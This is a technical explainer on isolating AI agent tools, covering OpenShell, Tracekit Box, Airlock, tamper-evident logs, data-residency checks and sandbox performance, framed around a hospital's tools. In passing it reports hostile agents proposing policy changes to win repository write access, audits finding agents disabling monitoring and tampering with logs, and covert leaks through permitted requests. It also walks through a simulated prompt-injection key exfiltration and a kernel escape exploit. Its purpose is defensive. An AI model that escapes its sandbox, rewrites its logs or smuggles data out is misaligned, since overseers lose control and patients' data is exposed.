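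### One request through OpenShell

OpenShell is open-source, and NVIDIA made it part of a larger safety platform that the company announced on 28 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, explain how its parts divide the work. If the hospital ran the converter in OpenShell, a download would go like this:

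1. An administrator gives the licence key and a policy to the gateway, the central program that manages the sandboxes. The policy allows only GET requests to `packs.example.com`.
2. The gateway uses a component called the compute driver to start two containers. One is the sandbox, and the other holds the supervisor, which will check the converter's connections. The driver also blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor.
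3. Inside the sandbox, a small unprivileged program called the broker starts the converter under a Landlock ruleset and a seccomp filter.
4. The letter turns out to be in Polish, so the converter tries to connect to the maker's server. The filter intercepts the system call, and the broker forwards the request to the supervisor.
5. The supervisor checks the destination and the method against the policy. Both are acceptable, so it replaces the placeholder with the licence key.
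6. The supervisor opens its own connection to the server and relays the Polish pack to the converter.

If the converter tries to POST the text of the letter to the same server, the supervisor rejects the request at step 5. If the converter bypasses the broker, it still can't reach the internet, because the driver blocked every other route at step 2.

OpenShell can also apply different rules to different programs in one sandbox. In Red Hat's example, a policy lets only the agent's own program reach `api.github.com`. OpenShell identifies each program by a hash of its file. Per-program rules are useful when several tools share a sandbox, but an attacker who controls the sandbox's kernel could presumably make one program pass for another.

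NVIDIA says an administrator can change the network rules while a sandbox is running, but the file and process rules stay fixed until someone recreates the sandbox. An agent can therefore ask for more access partway through a task, which gives attackers another target. Biometric Update describes an NVIDIA test in which hostile agents tried to get write access to a protected code repository by proposing policy changes, over ten half-hour sessions and two two-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and the agents never wrote to the repository. The result favours putting a mechanical check behind an AI reviewer. But NVIDIA ran the test on its own product with a single repository, and a malformed proposal is probably easier for software to catch than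 a well-formed one.

### Where to put the enforcer

The supervisor holds the keys and applies the rules, so an attacker who takes it over controls both. In the older design that NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes, the supervisor ran inside the sandbox and started the agent as a restricted child process. An agent that gained administrator rights in the sandbox could have switched off the rules and read the keys. NVIDIA (2026) now says the supervisor runs completely separately from the sandbox. If the two are containers on one machine, a flaw in their shared kernel could still expose both.

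Tracekit Box runs the agent's whole job in a Firecracker microVM and keeps the proxy and the keys on the host. The microVM communicates with the host through three numbered channels, which carry commands, network traffic and start-up settings. Ghosh decided against putting a monitor inside the microVM because code with administrator rights there could kill the monitor or feed it false information. An attacker could try the usual ways out of a microVM, or look for a flaw in the host program that reads the microVM's messages.

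Tracekit Box also controls how files leave the microVM. It returns the agent's work as a list of changes and checks each file before writing anything to the user's project. It requires explicit consent for files that could run code later, such as settings for automated builds. This addresses the main weakness of the shared project folder in Fedora Magazine's guide.

The first version doesn't yet use Firecracker's "jailer", a program that confines Firecracker with namespaces and control groups, so an attacker who broke into Firecracker would meet less resistance on the host than in a well-configured system. The first version passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which included attempts to fetch the cloud credentials address and to send a key in the wrong header. Ghosh acknowledges that these attacks were scripted and that nobody has yet put a capable agent in the sandbox and told it to escape.

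NVIDIA's Sentry moves part of the enforcement to the BlueField-4, a network card with its own processor. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) explains that in one of NVIDIA's server designs, the card sits between the agent and its model, so Sentry can monitor the traffic independently of the agent. NVIDIA says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds. An attacker who took over the server's kernel would still have to get past the card. However, Sentry is an optional addition to OpenShell, and a hospital that rents ordinary cloud machines can't install it.

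None of these arrangements would suit the patient analysis without changes. Tracekit Box, for example, keeps the proxy and its keys in the host's ordinary memory, where the cloud provider can read them.

### Airlock: a second confidential VM

Abdollahi and colleagues, of Imperial College London and Microsoft, designed Airlock to keep enforcing a policy even if the agent and the host are both hostile. They assume the attacker controls the agent, its tools and the kernel of the virtual machine they run in. The host's operating system and hypervisor may also be malicious and help the agent. A hostile host is plausible because an agent that escapes from a virtual machine may end up in control of the host.

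Airlock uses two confidential VMs on Arm's CCA. The "workload" VM contains the agent, its tools and OpenShell's broker. The "Airlock" VM contains the supervisor, the gateway and the compute driver. The Airlock VM also operates the workload VM's two devices for contact with the outside, a socket device and a file system.

Airlock sends data between the two virtual machines (VMs) through a region of memory that only they can access. Otherwise the host could read or alter the data, because it normally operates a VM's devices. Each VM has a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. The Realm Management Monitor, the firmware that manages the memory of Arm's confidential VMs, checks that the policies are consistent and that the measurements match the software it loaded. It then sets up the shared region, removes any memory that the workload VM shares with the host and blocks any further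 memory sharing between them. Nobody can change the policies after that. Airlock also extends the firmware so that one VM can notify the other directly when data is waiting.

If the converter runs in the workload VM and takes over the VM's kernel, it can switch off Landlock and seccomp there and impersonate the broker. But if it tries to open another patient's letter, the request goes to the Airlock VM, which checks it against the file policy and blocks it. If it tries to upload the current letter, the request goes to the supervisor, which also blocks it. Omega, by contrast, keeps its enforcer in the same confidential VM as the agents and relies on the processor's privilege levels to protect the enforcer.

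Airlock makes four guarantees, provided that the hardware, the firmware and all the software in the Airlock VM work correctly:

- File and network requests remain subject to the policy after an attacker takes over the workload VM.
- The workload VM can't read the credentials in the Airlock VM, which uses them only for approved requests. (A careless server could still send a key back in its reply.)
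- The host can't read or alter what passes between the two VMs, or impersonate either of them.
- The agent can't block or alter the log, and earlier records survive even if an attacker later takes over the Airlock VM.

The guarantees don't cover physical attacks, denial of service or the misuse of remote services that the policy allows. The converter could therefore still leak a patient number by encoding it in its choice of language packs. Airlock reduces secret signalling between the agent and the host but doesn't eliminate it. For example, the workload VM has to involve the host when it reads certain device settings, and a hostile agent could encode data in the values or timing of those requests. Files on disk need separate protection, or the host could replace them with old copies.

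When the researchers built Airlock, nobody could buy a processor with CCA. They used QEMU, which imitates the missing features in software, to check that Airlock worked. They measured its speed on a Radxa Rock 5B+, a small development board, with OpenCCA software standing in for the missing hardware, so the timings are approximations. The experiments didn't include any attacks, and the case for Airlock's security rests on an analysis of its design.

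| What they measured | Comparison | Airlock | Change |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Median time for a signal and reply between two VMs | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds | 74% lower |
| Exchange of 64-byte messages | 35.3 microseconds, within one VM | 30.9 microseconds | 12% lower |
| Exchange of 256-kilobyte messages | 171.8 microseconds, within one VM | 374.5 microseconds | 118% higher |
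| Socket throughput | Two processes in one VM | 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second | 51 to 70% lower |
| Throughput of small writes forced to disk at once | Direct access to the disk | Access through the Airlock VM | 35% lower |
| Average time for a whole task | 85.7 seconds, with OpenShell in one VM | 91.4 seconds | 7% higher |

The signalling is faster than the usual way to connect two VMs. This reduces the overhead of Airlock's design, but a system with everything in one VM wouldn't have that overhead. The large loss of throughput should matter little for most tools, since few need several gigabits per second. In the 12 timed tasks, the agent spent over 70% of its time waiting for the model, which hid most of the slowdown. Excluding the model and remote services, the time rose by 33%, from 15.5 to 20.7 seconds, which is the better guide for a tool that does long calculations of its own. The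 comparison system also ran in a confidential VM, so none of these figures includes the overhead of memory encryption.

A hospital can't yet use Airlock if its cloud provider runs AMD or Intel servers. Abdollahi and colleagues say a version for those processors would require the manufacturers' cooperation, and they expect the AMD version to be harder.

### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

The policy will sometimes allow a connection that turns out to be harmful, and the hospital then needs to find out what happened. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the sandbox logs every decision to allow or deny a connection, with the destination, program and reason. But an ordinary log is only as reliable as the machine that stores it. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits have found agents disabling their monitoring and tampering with logs.

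A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable. Each record includes a hash of the record before it, so anyone who alters an old record breaks the chain from that point on. An attacker who controls the logging program could still rebuild the entire chain, so a copy of the records, or at least of their hashes, must be kept where the attacker can't change it.

Airlock sends its records in batches, every two seconds by default, to Azure Confidential Ledger, a Microsoft service that accepts new entries but never alters or removes old ones. A new HTTPS connection must wait for the ledger to confirm its record, which added 259 milliseconds per connection in the tests and brought the average task to 95.0 seconds. File accesses don't wait, so an attacker who took over the Airlock VM could erase the last few seconds of file-access records. Airlock writes a record every ten seconds even when nothing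 is happening, so an auditor can distinguish an idle agent from a log that has stopped. The log also includes the Airlock VM's attestation evidence, which shows what software produced the records.

In Tracekit Box, a separate program called the signer approves and signs each command, connection and file change before it happens. If the signer stops responding, Tracekit Box blocks all further actions. At the end of a job, the user can export the records as a file that anyone can verify offline. In all of Ghosh's published examples, though, the signer ran under the same user account as the rest of Tracekit Box. The agent couldn't reach it, but any other program under that account could have signed false records. Ghosh recommends running the signer under a separate account and using a witness on another machine.

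If the converter's maker proved dishonest, the hospital could use these logs to work out which letters the converter had opened and when it had contacted the server, and warn the right patients. But the log can't stop a leak that the policy permits, and the seven requests that spell out a patient number would appear as normal, approved downloads. Neither system records everything that happens inside the workload's own virtual machine, and in Airlock, records made after an attacker has taken over the Airlock VM are useless. Ghosh points out that a job can be harmful even if its log is verified, because verification only proves that the record is intact.

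The log can also leak a little information. Airlock records file requests and sends those records to Microsoft's ledger, so the hospital should keep patients' names out of file names.

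## Can a tool be made to run in a given country, and can anyone check?

The patient analysis, tool D, must stay in the EU. A confidential VM can't ensure this, because it hides its memory equally well in Frankfurt and in Virginia, and its attestation report identifies the chip and the software but not where they are.

### Storage, processing and control

A requirement that data "stay in the EU" can refer to where the provider stores the data, where programs process it, or whose staff and courts can access it. The first two together are usually called data residency. A provider can meet one of these requirements and still fail another.

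| Requirement | How it could fail while the others hold |
| :- | :- |
| Storage | A nightly backup copies the encrypted records to Virginia, while the key stays in Frankfurt. |
| Processing | The records stay on a disk in Frankfurt, but the analysis runs in Virginia and reads them over the network. |
| Control | The disk and the analysis are both in Frankfurt, but an engineer in Seattle can log in, or a US court orders the provider's parent company to hand over the records. |

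The processing requirement also applies to the model that receives the tool's result and the service that collects its logs. If either is in the US, any patient data it receives has left the EU.

Storage is the hardest of the three to check from outside. Ider and Laurent (2025) argue in *GeoFINDR* that trying to locate cloud data is pointless, because providers keep several copies and can also move data physically. Finding a copy in Frankfurt doesn't rule out another in Virginia. They try to locate the virtual machine instead, since that is where programs decrypt the data.

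### What EU law requires

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, doesn't generally require personal data to stay in the EU. Article 44 allows transfers to a "third country", meaning one outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), if the organisations involved meet the conditions in Chapter V. These conditions bind both the hospital, which decides what to do with the data, and the cloud provider, which processes it on the hospital's behalf.

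The article also covers onward transfers, and the UK's copy of the chapter, *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations* (2022), sets out the rule in full. If the hospital lawfully sent a letter to the document converter's maker in one third country and the maker passed it to a subcontractor in another, the conditions would apply again.

The chapter offers several legal routes, which intersoft consulting's *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations* lists by article. The simplest is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough. Without one, an organisation can use safeguards such as standard contract terms or binding rules within a group of companies. The chapter also allows narrow exceptions for specific situations.

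The hospital's rule for tool D is therefore stricter than the GDPR's rules on transfers. It might come from national health law, a contract or the hospital's own policy, and the hospital should write down which of the three requirements it means. Keeping the files in the EU doesn't guarantee compliance with the GDPR. If a support engineer at a company in a third country opens the records on a screen, that can count as a transfer, even though the files never leave the German disk.

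### Regions and node labels

Customers usually choose a location by picking a cloud region, a named group of data centres in one area. Isik, AWS's chief technologist for its sovereign cloud, says in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* that the content AWS customers upload stays in the region they select. He distinguishes this content from metadata such as roles, permissions, resource tags and configurations, which customers can also keep in the EU if they use AWS's separate European Sovereign Cloud. A hospital that uses an ordinary region should therefore keep patients' names out of resource tags.

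A company may also run one Kubernetes system across machines in several places. The provider's software or an administrator labels each machine with its region, such as `topology.kubernetes.io/region=eu-central-1`. The description of tool D's pod requires that label, so the scheduler, which assigns pods to machines, can assign the pod only to a machine that has it.

This works well against accidents, but the label is only text in Kubernetes' database, so anyone with enough administrator rights can put a German label on an American machine. The usual form of the rule also applies only when the scheduler places the pod, so correcting a false label later doesn't move a pod that is already running.

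### Location tags in hardware

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) worked with Intel and other companies on a label that is harder to forge. Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2015), in *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, describe a working prototype, which stores the location in a trusted platform module (TPM), a tamper-resistant chip for keys and measurements:

1. Someone with physical access to the server turns on its hardware security features. The organisation then writes a location tag into the TPM.
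2. Whenever the hypervisor starts, the server measures its firmware and hypervisor and records these measurements in the TPM along with the tag.
3. The server sends signed hashes of all this to a "trust authority", which compares them with the values it expects.
4. The management software moves a virtual machine to the server only if the server passes and its tag satisfies the customer's policy.
5. The checks continue while the server runs, for example every five minutes.

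Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, extended the idea to containers and used the tag to control access to keys. A key broker releases the key to an encrypted container image after attestation, much as in Confidential Containers, but the server also needs an allowed tag. This improves on a scheduling rule because a server tagged "Virginia" couldn't decrypt the image even if an administrator ignored the rule and started the analysis there.

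The 2022 prototype protects passwords in a similar way. Anyone with access to the relevant part of the system, including cloud administrators, can read Kubernetes' ordinary secrets. In the prototype, a helper beside the program collects evidence of what the program is and where its server is, and a service on the server signs it. A separate secret store checks the signature, the expiry date and the policy before it releases the password.

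However, a TPM can't detect its location. It proves only that the server still carries the tag somebody wrote. If a technician tagged a server in Virginia as "Germany", or someone moved a correctly tagged server across a border, every check would still pass. The method suits an organisation that tags its own machines or trusts the people who do. Tagging also doesn't hide the server's memory from administrators, so the hospital would still need a confidential VM for tool D.

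### Adding a location sensor

NIST's series later covered the management of machine identities (Bartock, 2023, *Hardware-Enabled Security for Container Platforms*). Work on location has since moved to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. In April 2025, it published a standard format for attestation evidence, *The Entity Attestation Token (EAT)* (Lundblade, Mandyam and colleagues, 2025). The format has a field for location, and *The Proximate Location Claim* (Mandyam, 2024) proposes another for a device's position relative to a second device. Standard fields make it easier to exchange a location but don't make the location more likely to be true.

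*Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the written tag with a reading from a sensor, such as a satellite receiver or a mobile modem. The server's TPM signs a single statement that covers the location reading, the state of the firmware and operating system, and a hash of the program that manages identities on the server. The statement also includes a new random number, as in tool D's attestation, so the provider can't combine an old location with a recent software check. An earlier version, *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (2026), lists AI agents as one use. An agent could reach sensitive data only after its host had shown that the host was untampered and inside the approved area.

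The sensor is now the weak point. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that a TPM will sign a false reading, and that a radio transmitter near the receiver can imitate satellite signals. They recommend using signals with cryptographic authentication, which Europe's Galileo satellites provide, and checking the reading against the mobile network's record of the device's location. Because a mobile operator can also lie, or a government can force it to, they treat that record only as supporting evidence.

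The proposal also leaves open who should maintain the map that matches coordinates to legal jurisdictions, and under what authority. It is an individual draft that the IETF has not endorsed, so a hospital can't expect a cloud provider to offer it.

### How a quick reply limits distance

Signal delay offers a check that doesn't depend on a tag or a sensor. Suppose a landmark, meaning a machine at a known place, sends a message and gets a reply after a time *t*. If signals travel at speed *v*, the responder's distance *d* satisfies

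*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

because the signal has to travel there and back. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, roughly two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A reply after 4 milliseconds therefore puts the responder within 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km.

If the landmark is in Frankfurt, being within 400 km of it doesn't show that a machine is in the EU, since Zurich is about 300 km away. A 2-millisecond reply would, because it puts the machine within 200 km of Frankfurt, and everywhere in that range is in the EU. Several landmarks can narrow the area further, because the machine must be inside the circle around each of them.

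The 200 km figure assumes ordinary fibre. Radio links and some newer fibres carry signals at close to the vacuum speed of 300 km per millisecond, so a strict bound for the 4-millisecond reply is 600 km.

### Slow replies and relays

A slow reply proves little about where a machine is. If the reply to Frankfurt takes 40 milliseconds, the machine could be anywhere within 4,000 km, a range that includes Frankfurt, Moscow and Cairo. The machine might be nearby but busy, the message might have taken a detour, or the provider might have delayed the reply. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, point out that a hostile host can lengthen the delay but can't reduce it below the true travel time. The hospital should treat a slow reply as a failed test, without concluding that the machine is abroad.

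A quick reply can also mislead, because it locates only the machine that answered. A provider could put a small server in Frankfurt to answer the hospital's messages while the analysis runs in Virginia. To prevent this, the hospital can send a random number and require a signature from a key that never leaves the processor doing the analysis. The Frankfurt server would then have to forward the number to Virginia, about 6,500 km away. The round trip takes at least 65 milliseconds over fibre, which is far too slow to pass the timing check.

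Signing takes time too, and each millisecond of it adds 100 km to the bound. Distance-bounding protocols, introduced in 1993, reduce this problem by timing a rapid exchange of single bits and leaving the signature until afterwards. The processor that does the work has to take part in the exchange itself, because the relay would work again if software could copy the secret bits to the Frankfurt server.

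### GeoFINDR and the GPU certificate

GeoFINDR, a program by Ider and Laurent, runs inside the virtual machine it locates. A test from outside would often reach only the provider's front-end server. GeoFINDR takes its landmarks from RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement devices with about 850 suitable "anchors" at verified positions.

Real routes vary too much to convert each delay directly into a distance. In Ider and Laurent's example, machines with a delay of about 20 milliseconds were anywhere from 250 to 1,100 km from the landmark. GeoFINDR instead compares the virtual machine with anchors at known positions. It measures the delay from the virtual machine to about 16 anchors near the location the provider claims, then searches for other anchors with similar delays to the same 16. These are probably close to the virtual machine, so GeoFINDR measures the delay to each of them and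 calculates a weighted average of their positions. It repeats the process from this new position until two successive estimates are less than 100 km apart.

Ider and Laurent tested this with one computer on a campus 25 km south of Paris. They gave GeoFINDR the true location and 23 false ones, from Amsterdam to Melbourne. With anchors near Paris, the error was about 22 km for both true and false claims, and an audit took under two minutes. They then removed those anchors, leaving the nearest ones in Reims, 135 km away, and Tours, 185 km away. The error rose to 304 km for the true claim and averaged 164 km for the false ones. Only 4 of the 24 estimates came within 50 km.

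The GeoFINDR paper stresses that the tool could still detect lies in the second set-up, but the false locations were on average about 3,400 km from the truth, which made them easier to detect. GeoFINDR also treats a claim as false if its estimate is more than 100 km from the claimed location, so it would have rejected an honest provider's claim that its machine was near Paris.

The tests don't show that GeoFINDR can resist a provider that interferes with the measurements. They falsified only the claimed location, and Ider and Laurent leave private high-speed links, VPN tunnels and tampering for later work. GeoFINDR uses ordinary pings, which carry no signature, so a provider that controls the network could presumably answer them itself with whatever delays it chose.

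Alpay and Alpay measured rented GPUs, mostly from the outside. In their best test, 169 RIPE Atlas devices around the world contacted a server with an NVIDIA B200. One device reported a reply too fast to be possible from its registered position, so they excluded that device. The other 168 placed the server within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the server was at most 79 km away from it. They placed an older V100, whose nearest reliable landmark was further away, within 270 km of its claimed location. Both tests rejected all 11 false locations.

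A cruder test on a server in Sofia got replies from only 30 landmarks, and the tightest bound was 3,168 km. It accepted Reykjavik as well as Sofia, and rejected only false locations on other continents. The hospital needs a finer distinction, because Sofia is about 50 km from Serbia, which isn't in the EU.

Alpay and Alpay also try to rule out relays. Their program times how long each part of the GPU takes to reach different regions of memory, and they treat the resulting pattern as the chip's fingerprint. The certificate contains hashes of the fingerprint and the location evidence. They argue that this prevents relaying because a relay couldn't reproduce the fingerprint.

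The published tests don't prove that a tool ran in a given country. The RIPE Atlas devices timed an ordinary network connection, which a relay could have answered, while the GPU measured its fingerprint separately. Putting both records in one certificate makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't prove that the same machine produced them. The fingerprint test compared two different GPU models, and Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research for the claim that two cards of the same model can be told apart.

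Some governments also want location checks to help enforce export controls. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI chips able to report their location could help, because owners could show that nobody had diverted them. A smuggler has a much stronger reason to build a relay than a cloud provider with a contract and a reputation to protect. For the hospital, a delay test is a useful check for mistakes and simple lies, as long as there are landmarks nearby. The hospital should repeat the test while tool D runs, since the provider can move a virtual machine after it passes.

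### Staff, ownership and foreign courts

A delay test can't show who can log in to a machine or who can order its owner to hand over data. AWS makes promises about both for its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg in January 2026.

According to Isik, the AWS European Sovereign Cloud has no critical dependence on AWS infrastructure outside the EU. Only EU residents working in the EU run the data centres and provide support, and AWS is gradually moving to a staff made up entirely of EU citizens. A new German parent company oversees three local subsidiaries. The cloud could keep running indefinitely if the EU were cut off from the rest of the world, and authorised staff have a copy of the source code needed to maintain it. This ability to run independently would help keep the service available if, for example, a foreign government ordered Amazon to withdraw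 it, but it does not keep data secret.

If AWS keeps these promises, the engineer in Seattle can't log in, but the court order is harder to deal with. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires providers under US jurisdiction to hand over data in their "possession, custody, or control", even if they store it abroad. Ider and Laurent give avoiding this law as one reason to verify where a cloud machine is, but keeping the machine abroad isn't enough, because the law's reach depends on who controls the data.

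Critics of sovereign clouds run by American companies therefore argue that a German data centre and a German subsidiary are not enough. Amazon still owns the business, and an owner can usually replace a subsidiary's managers. Some details of Isik's account support them. One of the two managing directors is also an AWS vice-president of sales, and only two of the five advisory board members are independent of Amazon.

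AWS answers that no one outside the EU has operational control of the cloud and that its leaders must obey European law. The GDPR gives those leaders a reason to refuse a foreign order. Under Article 48, EU countries may recognise or enforce such an order for personal data only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, although other provisions in the same chapter may still permit the transfer. The dispute is about whether Amazon could make its German company comply. If it could, a US court might decide that Amazon controls the data, regardless of the German company's articles of association.

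Attestation can't resolve this either. Krishnan and colleagues mention an Intel scheme that lets a remote party establish who physically possesses a server. Here the scheme could show that a German company possesses it, but the critics object to that company's parent.

The critics are right that a sovereign cloud doesn't put data beyond the reach of foreign law, though it should make everyday access from abroad much harder. The hospital would be better protected if the provider had nothing readable to hand over, which is the purpose of tool D's attested key release. An order to the provider would then produce encrypted data, unless the provider was willing and able to attack its own hardware. Choosing a European-owned provider would also remove the American parent company. Neither step removes American companies from the trusted computing base, because AMD and Intel design the processors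 and supply their security firmware.

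## How do the environments compare in speed, density and ease of use?

Running all four of the hospital's tools in confidential VMs would protect the date calculator very well but make it very slow. Overhead is the main reason to give different tools different environments. Ease of use matters too, because people turn off a sandbox that interferes with their work.

### Start-up time

An agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so small start-up delays add up. Wang and Zheng list approximate start-up times of 6 milliseconds for their own Sandlock, 30 for bubblewrap, 100 for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for rootless Docker, which runs containers without administrator rights.

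Of these five figures, the paper describes a test only for Sandlock's. The test, run on a modest workstation, timed a command that prints one line of text, first with no sandbox, then in Sandlock and in ordinary Docker. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds. Docker took roughly a quarter of a second, about 44 times as long as Sandlock.

Published figures differ on whether a container or a microVM starts faster, though both usually take well under a second. Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI, gives about 90 milliseconds for a container from Daytona and 150 for a Firecracker microVM from E2B, two companies that rent out sandboxes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts E2B's figure at under 200, and Fedora Magazine's *Sandbox AI coding agents with microVMs on Fedora Linux* says microVMs start in "hundreds of milliseconds".

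Confidential VMs boot much more slowly. Bodea and colleagues, who designed Omega, measured about 18 seconds for an ordinary one, which holds a single agent. A smaller guest system would presumably boot faster.

Suppose the assistant makes forty tool calls to answer a doctor's question, and each call gets a fresh environment. Environments that start in 6 milliseconds would add 0.24 seconds in total. Firecracker would add 4 seconds at Wang and Zheng's figure, and rootless Docker would add 12 seconds. Confidential VMs, at 18 seconds each, would add 12 minutes, plus time for attestation.

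These figures leave out the time a tool needs to load its own software, which is often longer. Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Readie*, started a container with three Python packages for data analysis and machine learning on a machine that had no copy of the container's image. The container took 17.4 seconds to be ready, nearly as long as a confidential VM takes to boot. Downloading and unpacking the packages took 15 of those seconds. Even with the packages on disk and already compiled, importing one of them took between 1 and 2.8 seconds.

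Importing one such package in each of forty fresh environments would take the hospital's Python interpreter between 40 seconds and nearly two minutes, so the hospital would gain little by choosing a sandbox that starts in 6 milliseconds over one that starts in 100.

The time a model takes to generate output also makes some of the delay less noticeable. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) tested four models and found that running code in the sandbox took only 1.9% to 3.5% of the total time.

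### Running speed and density

Once a tool has started, a restricted process runs at almost full speed. Wang and Zheng tested the Redis database and found no measurable loss of throughput in Sandlock and a loss of about 24% in Docker. When Sandlock's supervisor had to handle network messages itself, a short message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The extra 35 microseconds are too little to notice in a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

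Confidential VMs lose some speed on storage. In Bodea and colleagues' tests, an ordinary VM made 380,000 small random reads per second and a confidential one made 273,000, or 28% fewer. Writes dropped by 16%.

Containers also use little memory. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, each sandbox was a container that used about 50 megabytes when idle and 200 at its peak. Running 512 of them took 100 gigabytes, or 5% of the server's memory, so about 10,000 would fit, although the server would probably run short of processor time first. The containers shared a single 1.1-gigabyte image and installed other packages as needed, which saves disk space but adds back the download delay.

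Bodea and colleagues cite a limit of about 500 confidential VMs per machine on AMD's SEV-SNP. The limit comes from the technology rather than from their measurements, and adding memory wouldn't raise it.

They also simulated a service with 10,000 agents and a million requests over 12 hours, based on traffic records from Microsoft's Azure cloud. With one confidential VM per agent, the median wait before a task started was 1.8 seconds, twice as long as with containers, though most users would hardly notice the difference. The median is far below the boot time, presumably because a VM was already running for most requests. The slowest 1% of tasks waited at least 38 seconds, 22.5 times the figure for containers.

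### The five environments side by side

The last column of the table refers to the three dangers described at the start: a tool harms the host, tools harm each other, or the host spies on a tool. The column covers the case where each tool has its own environment.

| Environment | Start-up time | Running cost | How many fit on a machine | Compatibility | Dangers it addresses |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
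| Restricted process | 6 ms (Sandlock) to about 30 ms (bubblewrap) | Almost none, unless a supervisor handles each message | Depends on the tools' own memory | Runs the host's own programs, but some need extra permissions | Harm to the host and to other tools, unless the kernel has a flaw |
| Container | About 90 to 300 ms, if the image is already there | Small; 24% lower throughput in one database test | More than 500 in 100 GB of memory | Most Linux software | The same two, with the same weakness |
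| gVisor | About 200 ms | High for programs that make many system calls | Depends on memory, including a Sentry for each sandbox | Some Linux features are missing | The same two, with much less exposure to flaws in the host's kernel |
| MicroVM | About 100 ms to several hundred | Low for calculation, higher for disk and network | Depends on memory, including a kernel for each guest | Most Linux software, but GPUs are difficult | The same two, unless the hypervisor or a virtual device has a flaw |
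| Confidential VM | About 18 s | 16% to 28% slower storage than an ordinary VM | About 500 with SEV-SNP | Needs special processors and attestation | All three, except for physical attacks on the server |

None of the five environments stops a tool from sending data over a connection it is allowed to use, so the network rules at the sandbox's edge matter as much as the choice of environment. Red Hat (2026) demonstrated this by running three copies of a coding agent: one in a Kata virtual machine with no network rules, one in NVIDIA's OpenShell on an ordinary container, and one in OpenShell inside a Kata virtual machine.

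In the first attack, a command read the agent's environment variables, which often hold keys, and sent them to another pod. Red Hat ran the command directly, to simulate a prompt injection that had already succeeded. The Kata virtual machine let the data out, while OpenShell's proxy blocked it.

The second attack used Copy Fail, a real flaw in Linux kernels from 2017 onwards. It lets any program change the copy of a file that the kernel keeps in memory, even if the program has only read access to the file. Containers made from the same image share these copies, so a change in one container showed up in another. The exploit worked inside OpenShell despite Landlock and seccomp, but failed in the Kata virtual machine. The agent with both OpenShell and Kata withstood both attacks.

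The Kata layer is Red Hat's own product, and the company recommends combining it with NVIDIA's OpenShell. It also chose one attack to suit each layer, so the test was likely to favor using both. The demonstration is still useful because the kernel flaw was real and attackers had already exploited it elsewhere. Red Hat argues that seccomp can't reasonably block Copy Fail, because the exploit uses a kernel encryption interface that other software needs. But that depends on whether the tool being sandboxed needs sockets, because the exploit starts by opening a special kind of socket. The date calculator needs none, so a filter that blocked all sockets would have stopped the exploit without affecting the calculator.

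### Warm pools and snapshots

A warm pool is a set of sandboxes started before they are needed. Each call takes one from the pool, and the harness starts a replacement in the background. The user no longer waits for a sandbox to start, but the hospital still has to start one for each call and keep the idle ones in memory.

On average, the number of sandboxes starting up at any moment is the rate of calls multiplied by the start-up time. If the patient analysis receives a call every six seconds and each confidential VM takes 18 seconds to boot, an average of three are booting at a time, and the hospital needs more in reserve for busy periods. The booting and reserve VMs all count towards the limit of 500. The hospital should release the key to the patient records only when a call arrives.

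Snapshots avoid some of the setup work and shorten startup time. The system prepares one sandbox, saves its memory, and starts later sandboxes as copies with the packages already loaded. In Sivaraman and colleagues' tests, restoring a snapshot took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds, while importing the same package took at least a second.

Large snapshots are slower to restore. For a snapshot of *m* megabytes, Sivaraman and colleagues found that the time in seconds was roughly

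*t* = 0.32 + 0.0031 × *m*

so 100 megabytes takes about 0.6 seconds and 1,000 would take about 3.4. One snapshot that contained every popular package would therefore slow down the scripts that need only a few. Readie instead keeps a set of small snapshots, which it chooses by analysing about 15,000 earlier scripts. For each new script, it estimates how long each snapshot would take to restore and how long the missing packages would take to import, then picks the snapshot with the lowest total. This made start-up 3 to 22 times faster than existing methods that used the same amount of storage, and whole runs 1.3 to 3.3 times faster.

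It is hard to predict what a snapshot will need to contain. In 31% of the 6,833 agent sessions that Sivaraman and colleagues examined, the agent imported new packages after its first turn, because it chose each step after seeing the result of the previous one.

Sandlock applies the same idea to restricted processes, with less overhead. It loads a program once and then makes confined copies that share the loaded memory until they change it. Making 1,000 copies took about half a second.

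Readie runs each script in its own container and destroys the container afterwards, so one user's data doesn't pass to the next. But every container started from the snapshot inherits its contents, which could include a malicious package or, as AWS warns about its own snapshots, a random key. An ordinary snapshot wouldn't work for the patient analysis, because the host could save only encrypted memory, and the next confidential VM would have a different encryption key.

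### What reuse risks

Keeping one sandbox for many calls spends the least time on start-up. If all forty calls in the earlier example shared a confidential VM, the hospital would wait 18 seconds for start-up instead of 12 minutes.

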